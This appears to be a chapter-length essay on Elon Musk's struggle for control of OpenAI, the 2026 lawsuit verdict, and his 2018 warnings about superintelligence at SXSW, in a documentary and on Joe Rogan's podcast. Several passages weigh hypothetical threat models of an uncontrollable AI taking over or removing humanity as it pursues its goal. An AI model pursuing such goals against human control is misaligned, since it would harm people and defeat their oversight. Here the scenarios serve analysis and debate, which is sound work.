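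Musk had argued that Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman's greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that once the company was close to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual, so a threat to resign would not restrain him. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship" at DeepMind, and thought it foolish to respond by creating a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

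They argued that even if Musk sincerely intended to give up control, nobody could be sure he would still intend to once AGI was within reach. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

Musk replied nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough. This is the final straw." He said they could leave or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to stay. Within an hour he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept his earlier terms, which were no longer on offer. He did not respond to the argument about dictatorship.

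On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to keep the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee not to go off and do something else. Musk answered "Ok". OpenAI left this exchange out of its December timeline. The exchange helps Musk because it gave him a reason to think that the plan for a for-profit company had been dropped.

### Tesla and the capped-profit company

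Musk next tried to bring OpenAI into Tesla. His co-founders did not want to work there. They had already objected that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not fit OpenAI's mission, a concern similar to Musk's warning to the governors about shareholder pressure.

In January 2018 OpenAI considered raising money by selling a new digital currency. Musk first agreed, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), but on 31 January he told his co-founders that they would lose their credibility if they went ahead with the sale. He wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that his involvement would drop to near zero unless they fixed things.

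That night Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to lead AI work at Tesla, emailed Musk to argue for joining the two. He wrote that OpenAI could not match Google's spending and might even be helping Google for free by publishing its research. Tesla could become OpenAI's "cash cow" if full self-driving, which Karpathy expected in two or three years, sold enough cars. Musk forwarded the email with the comment that Karpathy was "exactly right". He thought that even if OpenAI joined Tesla, its chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small, though not zero.

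His co-founders refused, and on 20 February Musk said goodbye to the staff. By OpenAI's account, he told them to pursue their own way of raising billions while he worked on advanced AI at Tesla. The "potential future conflict" in that day's announcement was therefore a plan for a rival AGI project. On 25 March, Zilis reminded Musk that he was still technically a director and should send a one-line resignation, so he had still formally been on the board when he spoke at the SXSW festival two weeks earlier.

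He continued to advise OpenAI. On 26 December 2018 he wrote that without a dramatic change, the probability of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." He said several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." In Musk's view, one man now held humanity's future in his hands. OpenAI blacked out the man's name, but The Tech Emails Files, a collection of trial exhibits, gives it as "Demis".

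Musk was right that OpenAI needed much more money, but wrong about its chances of success. In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman became chief executive.

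Altman had sent Musk a draft of the announcement on 6 March and mentioned talks about a multibillion-dollar investment. Musk replied on the day of the announcement, asking Altman to make it "explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm".

### Musk's account

Musk gave his own explanation for leaving on Twitter in February 2019, just after OpenAI had demonstrated software that could write convincing fake news. He wrote that he had not been closely involved for more than a year and had to deal with "a painfully large number of engineering & manufacturing problems" at Tesla and SpaceX, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Left OpenAI to Focus on Tesla, SpaceX* (2019). He also "didn't agree with some of what [the] OpenAI team wanted to do", according to Futurism's *Elon Musk*. His explanation was franker than the official announcement, but he did not mention that the disagreement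 had been partly about his own control.

He testified about this at length in April 2026, in his lawsuit in Oakland, California. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk accuses OpenAI's leaders of 'looting the nonprofit' in court testimony* (2026) reported that he had felt entitled to initial control and the largest shareholding because he had provided much of the early money. He said his majority would have shrunk as investors joined, just as his stake in Tesla had fallen to about 15 per cent. OpenAI answered that he had given no assurance that his majority would shrink, according to Newsday (2026).

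When Sutskever and Brockman raised their objections, Musk concluded that they "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously", he said in Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Their email partly supports his account, since they admitted in it that they had been considering a final commitment only the day before. He thought they really wanted a for-profit company in which they owned as many shares as possible.

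Brockman's private notes from November 2017 are the best evidence for Musk's complaint. Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want" the for-profit company and that "we want him out". He also wrote that if they told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and converted it three months later, "then it was a lie". He predicted that Musk's story would "correctly" be that they had not been honest with him. Musk's lawyers quoted several of these lines, and OpenAI then published longer extracts. OpenAI argues that Brockman was explaining why they could not accept Musk's terms, that they never accepted them, and that Musk's side knew what they preferred. The longer extracts make Brockman look more scrupulous, but they still show him worrying that he was misleading Musk.

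Musk said in court that he could accept a for-profit company that served the nonprofit and capped investors' returns, which fairly describes the 2019 arrangement. He objected that the for-profit company had since become "the main thing". He described going from enthusiasm to uncertainty, and then to a conviction that OpenAI's leaders were "looting the nonprofit". In October 2022, on learning that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion, he texted Altman that it was "a bait and switch". Altman offered him shares, which Musk said "felt like a bribe".

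After Microsoft invested billions more, Musk complained in a post that Fortune (2023) printed that OpenAI was meant to be an open-source nonprofit and a "counterweight to Google", but had become a closed, "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". His complaint about openness is hard to reconcile with his emails. In January 2016, he replied "Yup" when Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science.

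### The verdict

The date Musk learned of OpenAI's plans became crucial because the law gave him three years to sue, and he did not sue until 2024. Altman had forwarded him a term sheet for a for-profit company on 31 August 2017. When OpenAI's lawyer asked about it, Musk said, "I didn't read the fine print, just the headline," according to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI becoming for-profit* (2026). He said Altman and others had reassured him that OpenAI would continue as a nonprofit.

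On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had the final decision, accepted the finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, along with a related claim against Microsoft. The jurors answered only the questions about the time limit (The Decoder, 2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

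Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge thought he would have a hard time because when the time limit expired was a question of fact, and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that by 26 May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the trial on his antitrust claims.

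### Fear of Google or a wish for control

Musk may have sought control of OpenAI because he believed Google would otherwise control AGI. Or he may have wanted control anyway, and the fear of Google gave him a good argument for it.

Musk's fear of Google looks genuine. In February 2016, while approving higher salaries for researchers, he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That was 18 months before anyone was bargaining over shares. He sent the "0%" email ten months after he left, when he had no stake in OpenAI to protect, and ended it by saying he really hoped he was wrong. The September 2017 board plan also counts in his favor, since he at least described a future in which others could outvote him.

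But the terms he held out for are harder to explain by fear alone. In April 2016, in a reply drafted for Maureen Dowd, he wrote that AI should be "not controlled by any one company or person". The following year his co-founders asked for a guarantee of this and never got it. Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract making his control temporary, and that when the co-founders asked what would happen if he died, he said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children" (Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026)). The "Honest Thoughts" email is better evidence, because Altman was a defendant with a great deal to lose, while Sutskever and Brockman wrote the email years before the lawsuit, when they still hoped Musk would stay.

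Musk could answer that only he could catch Google, so giving up control would mean conceding the race. His emails suggest that he believed something like this, which would explain why he wanted to be in charge at the start, but not why he could not agree to a firm end date for his control. Most likely, he was truly afraid of the wrong people controlling AGI and did not consider himself one of them.

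That differs from the fear he described to the governors, of a machine that pursues the wrong goal and cannot be stopped. In the published emails he wrote a lot about who would build AGI first and very little about how to make it safe. Both sides chose those emails to win a lawsuit, so the selection may be lopsided. OpenAI's lawyers said he had called employees who worked on safety "jackasses". When asked whether he had ever called an OpenAI employee a jackass, Musk said it was possible, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission* (2026).

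In March 2023 Musk started his own AI company, xAI, which was for-profit from the beginning and is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, and Musk said it created "some safety risk". When the lawyer asked whether xAI had that risk too, Musk said yes.

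## The SXSW talk and the Joe Rogan interview

On 11 March 2018, three weeks after OpenAI announced his departure, Musk took questions for 80 minutes at South by Southwest (SXSW), a technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas. His interviewer was Jonathan Nolan, co-creator of *Westworld*, a television series in which people abuse intelligent robots, with disastrous results. About a thousand people came at 12 hours' notice, and some chanted Musk's name before he appeared, according to Engadget's *Witnessing the Church of Elon Musk* (2018). Audience members submitted questions online and voted on them. Most of the resulting questions were easy, but someone asked why Musk was so much more worried about AI than other experts.

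### "Far more dangerous than nukes"

In his answer, Musk distinguished narrow AI from digital superintelligence. "Narrow AI is not a species-level risk," he said, according to Syrmopoulos's *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’*. He said narrow AI would lead to job losses and better weapons, but that only superintelligence threatened the species.

Musk cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, to show how fast AI was improving. He said that in six to nine months it went from losing to reasonably good players to beating the European champion, then the great Lee Sedol, then the world's best player (MedCity News printed this part of the talk at length). AlphaGo did beat all three, but over 19 months. It beat the European champion in October 2015, Lee in March 2016 and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017.

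*Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco, 2018) recounts that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself, reached a superhuman level in about 70 hours, and then beat AlphaGo by 100 games to none. A later version, AlphaZero, taught itself chess in four hours and defeated Stockfish, a leading chess program. Musk said it could play basically any game if you gave it the rules.

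That was an overstatement, because DeepMind had demonstrated AlphaZero on only three board games. In those games both players see everything, and a program can lose millions of times without harm, whereas a car cannot learn by crashing millions of times. Musk nevertheless expected self-driving to improve at the same rate. He predicted that by the end of 2019 self-driving cars would handle essentially all kinds of driving and be at least 100 to 200 per cent safer than a person, which did not happen. Progress in Go was a poor guide to progress in driving, but a better guide to progress in AI as a whole, which has improved faster since 2018 than most researchers expected.

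Musk then said that nobody would let people build nuclear warheads whenever they liked. He called AI "far more dangerous than nukes" and said it was therefore "insane" to have no oversight of it.

Whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons depends on how bad each disaster would be and how likely it is. Musk has a case on severity. A nuclear war would kill enormous numbers of people but would probably leave survivors. Unlike a warhead, a superintelligence could have goals, and if it wanted people out of the way, it could keep looking for the survivors. The only evidence Musk offered on likelihood was the speed of progress in Go. Thousands of nuclear weapons existed in 2018, but superintelligence did not. Somebody who thought superintelligence very unlikely could accept everything Musk said about its power and still worry more about nuclear war.

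The comparison with nuclear weapons also supports his case for oversight less than it seems to. Inspectors can track nuclear programs because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and hide, but anyone can copy software. A regulator could still monitor the large computer clusters that advanced AI needs, which Sutskever had described to Musk the previous summer.

Nuclear oversight came late. Countries signed the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, and nine countries now have them. Musk had told the governors that roughly this kind of regulation would fail for AI.

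At SXSW, Musk asked for a public body with "insight and then oversight" to confirm that everyone was developing AI safely. This was firmer than his remarks to Tesla's investors in August 2017, when he had stressed only insight. He presented the proposal as an exception to his general views on regulation, and in the same session compared civilization under too many rules to Gulliver tied down by tiny strings.

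Musk said the experts thought they were smarter than they were. He said they defined themselves by their intelligence, so they disliked the idea that a machine could be smarter and dismissed it. Perhaps some did, but that isn't evidence that they were wrong. Like calling Musk a drama queen, this argument addresses the person and not the claim.

### Steven Pinker and the self-driving cars

Two weeks earlier, Musk had used the distinction between narrow and general AI against Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who had just published *Enlightenment Now*, about human progress. Pinker had compared the fear of AI to dire predictions about the Y2K bug, a computer date error that caused little trouble in 2000, on a Wired podcast. He said that if Musk were serious he would "stop building those self-driving cars", and called him hypocritical for warning about AI while being its "most energetic purveyor",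 according to Schilling's *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker Over the Future*.

Musk replied on Twitter on 27 February that if even Pinker did not understand the difference between the narrow AI in a car and general AI, humanity was "in deep trouble". He wrote that general AI "literally" had a million times more computing power and an open-ended utility function. Morris (2018) sided with Musk in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard’s Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat* and called Pinker's remark "deeply silly".

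Musk was mostly right about the cars. His figure of a million for the computing power of a general AI was a guess, since no such system existed to measure. But the open-ended goal matters, because a general system could look for ways of reaching its goal that its makers never considered, while a driving program has one job and no means of doing anything else.

Musk was open to a much better charge of hypocrisy. He had co-founded and funded OpenAI, a laboratory that hoped to build general AI, and had spent the previous autumn trying to take control of it. Pinker could not have known about the emails, but OpenAI had announced its ambitions publicly. He seems to have missed them, because in *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book that Popular Science printed that spring, he wrote that, as far as he knew, there were "no projects to build an AGI".

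Pinker's serious argument in that extract is that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with motivation. He thinks humans want to dominate because natural selection favored that drive, and a machine that engineers design need not have it. He also considers general intelligence a muddled idea. He sees human intelligence as a collection of separate tools for separate problems, and describes the AI systems of the time as "idiot savants" that could each do only one thing.

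He then takes up the worry that an AI might follow a badly chosen goal too literally, as in Musk's stories about the spam filter and the hedge fund. He calls such stories self-refuting because they require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also require a machine smart enough to rewire human brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. Asked about Musk's distinction in an April interview with Quillette (*Steven Pinker*, 2018), he answered that a system pursuing one goal and ignoring all others would be "artificially stupid".

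Pinker's argument about the machine conflicts with his own first point. If understanding is separate from having goals, a machine can understand exactly what its makers meant and still have a different goal. His argument about the people is harder to answer, because engineers do normally test things before relying on them. But companies test less when they fear losing a race, as Musk had argued to the governors.

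Pinker also quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who pointed out that an AI that designed a faster chip would have to wait for a factory to make it. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could become superintelligent overnight, but it does not rule out this happening over several years. Pinker's claim about idiot savants was fair in 2018 but is much weaker now that a single language model can write software, translate novels and prove theorems.

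### The immortal dictator

Musk replied to the point about motivation in *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a 78-minute documentary by Chris Paine that premiered on 5 April 2018. Musk thought the film so important that he paid for everyone to stream it free that weekend. He then tweeted that it had 5 million views in 36 hours, according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk Is Paying For Free Streaming of a New Documentary* (2018).

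In the film he says that an AI with a goal would destroy humanity "as a matter of course" if humanity were in the way. It would not need to hate us, just as people who build a road through an anthill do not hate ants. This argument does not assume that an AI would want power, so Pinker's first objection does not apply to it. Musk then somewhat weakened the point by promoting the film on Twitter with a line from *Frankenstein*, a novel about a creature that does hate its maker.

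In the film's best-known line, Musk says that an evil dictator will at least die one day, but an AI never would, and people would be stuck with "an immortal dictator". *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018) reported that whoever developed superintelligence could become this dictator. In the longer quotation in *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* (Specktor, 2018), the dictator is the AI itself. Musk makes a separate point about the people who build it, saying that one company or a small group with superintelligence "could take over the world".

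Permanent tyranny would count as an existential risk even if nobody died, since civilization could not recover from it. But living forever would not be enough to make an AI dictator's rule permanent. Rebels, rivals and foreign armies have overthrown plenty of healthy dictators, and the AI would have to be able to defeat all of them. A tyranny can also survive a dictator's death, as in North Korea, where the Kim family has ruled for three generations.

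In the film, Musk proposes "democratized AI", which he calls the least scary future he can think of, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *New Film Explores Risks of AI*. This would help against a company that wanted to rule the world, but would do little about an AI that nobody could control, because it would give everyone such an AI. Months earlier, his co-founders at OpenAI had asked him to guarantee that he would not end up as the one person in charge.

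### Joe Rogan, September 2018

On the night of 6 to 7 September 2018, Musk talked for two and a half hours on the podcast of Joe Rogan, a comedian with one of the largest audiences in the United States. Rogan asked whether AI was one of his main worries. Musk said it was, but less than it used to be, "mostly due to taking more of a fatalistic attitude".

Musk told Rogan that he had tried for years to convince people to slow AI down and regulate it, and that "this was futile", according to The Singju Post's transcript. When Rogan said that nobody had listened, Musk repeated the words. He said he had met President Obama, met Congress, and spoken to "a meeting of all 50 governors". He must have meant the meeting in Providence, which not all 50 attended. He said Obama had listened, but he thought the others had not quite understood, had not thought the danger was near, or had not known what to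 do about it.

Musk again explained why rules come slowly, this time using seat belts as his example. He said the figures showed beyond doubt that belts saved lives, but car makers fought off any requirement for more than a decade, and many people died before regulators insisted. The history supports him. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, American law required belts in new cars from 1968, and no state made people wear them until 1984. Musk said regulators could not take ten years to act after AI becomes dangerous.

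The example also shows how difficult his own task was. Safety campaigners had crash statistics, and it still took them years. Musk had none.

Musk suggested that the government set up a committee to learn what was going on and later propose rules. Rogan did not want the government involved and told him, "I want you to handle this." Musk pointed out that he had no power to regulate other companies. Rogan then wondered whether the companies could agree among themselves, as people have agreed not to dump toxic waste in the ocean, but the conversation turned to the cruelty of chimpanzees.

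Musk's account of how regulation happens was almost the same as the one he had given the governors in 2017, and he still named no specific rule or date. The committee was a smaller request than an agency that could make companies pause. But he no longer talked as if early regulation could keep AI safe. He now said the outcome might be terrible or great, but "we will not control it".

He also told Rogan that the most likely danger on the way to serious AI was people using it against each other, because it would be so tempting as a weapon. He had touched on this in his tweets about a third world war, and the letter on autonomous weapons was almost entirely about it. This emphasis brought him closer to critics such as Walsh and Ford, who had wanted him to worry about weapons and cybercrime all along.

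This seems a weak reason for fatalism. Governments have long restricted weapons, with mixed results, and they can work on such restrictions without knowing how to control a superintelligence.

### Merging with the machines

Musk's one remaining idea was "If you can't beat it, join it." In 2016 he had co-founded Neuralink, which develops electronic brain implants. He told Rogan that its long-term purpose was to let people live in symbiosis with AI, an idea he had also raised at SXSW.

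Musk described the brain as two layers that already work together. The limbic system, the older part, produces drives and emotions, and the cortex does the thinking, mostly to satisfy those drives. He said AI would be a third layer. In his view, people with phones are already cyborgs of a sort because they use their phones to remember and calculate, but information moves between person and phone through "a tiny straw", largely because people type with their thumbs. He said an implant would widen that connection to "a giant river", and that if billions of people had one, the future would reflect their combined wishes.

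A faster connection would be useful, especially to somebody who cannot move, but it might not keep people in charge. A person with an implant could instruct an AI more quickly but would not think more quickly, and if the AI were vastly more intelligent, it would make nearly all the decisions. Musk hopes the AI would serve the cortex as the cortex serves the limbic system. But the cortex and limbic system evolved together in people, and nobody knows how to build an AI that would reliably keep serving the cortex in this way.

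The implants would also have to reach billions of people before superintelligence arrived. They would do nothing about the danger Musk had just called the most likely, because people who had merged with AI could still use it against each other.

Neuralink presented its work in July 2019. A surgical robot had sewn electrode-carrying threads, thinner than a hair, into the brains of rats. Musk hoped to begin human trials by the end of 2020, but the first patient did not receive an implant until January 2024. On 29 August 2019 he debated Jack Ma, the co-founder of the Chinese internet company Alibaba, at a government-backed AI conference in Shanghai. Ma said that AI was no threat to people, and Musk replied, "famous last words", according to BSS (2019). According to CGTN (2019), Ma argued that computers could never surpass human intelligence because humans had made them. AlphaGo's makers could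 not beat it at Go, so a machine can evidently outperform the people who made it. Musk said that people pictured AI as a smart human, but that it would be "much smarter than the smartest human" they would ever know (Cook (2019), in *Battle of the Billionaires*).

Musk had not entirely given up on regulation. In November 2019, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him to choose between research on AI safety, settling other planets and merging with AI. According to a transcript, Musk said that too little money went into safety and that AI should have a government agency like the Food and Drug Administration. The new comparison suits his argument well because drug companies have to show that a drug is safe before they sell it, but Congress gave the agency the power to require this in 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about a hundred people.

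### How far the warnings reached

Rogan's show gave Musk more time to explain himself than any newspaper had, but most people who only read about it afterwards probably learned little about AI. During the interview, Musk took a puff of a joint containing marijuana and tobacco. *Weed, Flamethrowers, and AI* (2018), a Bloomberg story published by Fortune, opened with the whiskey and the marijuana, then moved on to Tesla, its lawsuits and Musk's health. It included AI in a list of topics but reported nothing he had said about it. This was partly because of bad timing, as Musk had announced a plan to take Tesla off the stock market a month earlier and then dropped it, and regulators were investigating.

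*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) analysed eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Musk came up in 12 per cent of the articles, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary. Nearly 60 per cent were about new products and other industry announcements. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers, which was six times the share that relied on government sources.

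One article in eight is a lot for a man who ran a car company and a rocket company. But an article that mentions Musk may be about Tesla, may mock him, or may repeat one line about killer robots. The researchers also found that the coverage tended to treat AI as a private commercial matter and to undercut the role of public action. So although Musk was in the news, his main request, that governments step in, apparently did not shape the coverage.

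The second study was about opinion. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, two months after the film and three months before the Rogan interview. They asked, among other things, how machines with a high level of general intelligence would affect humanity:

| Expected effect on humanity | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5% |
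| On balance good | 21% |
| On balance bad | 22% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 12% |

Pessimists outnumbered optimists by 34 to 26 per cent, and about one American in eight took seriously the outcome Musk kept describing. Packt Hub reported that an overwhelming majority wanted AI and robots to be carefully managed, but only 26 per cent had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in the federal government on AI, compared with 41 per cent for technology companies. Rogan similarly said he would rather leave it to Musk.

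Neither study can show that Musk changed anyone's mind. The British researchers counted articles and did not ask readers what they believed. Zhang and Dafoe surveyed people only once, and the 12 per cent could have got the idea from Stephen Hawking or the *Terminator* films. To measure Musk's influence, researchers would have had to survey the same people before and after they heard him, or show his warnings to a random half of a sample.

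### "Nobody listened"

Governments have since done part of what Musk asked for. In November 2023 Britain set up an institute to test the most advanced models, which is close to the committee he described to Rogan, and in 2024 the European Union passed a broad law on AI. President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September 2026, Musk, Altman and Hassabis backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Musk may have had little to do with any of this, since AI had by then become powerful enough to frighten people on its own. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that six companies, including SpaceX, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters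 reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies were carrying out a White House accord of 29 September, which *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The accord is therefore more like the agreement among companies that Rogan had suggested than the regulator Musk had wanted.
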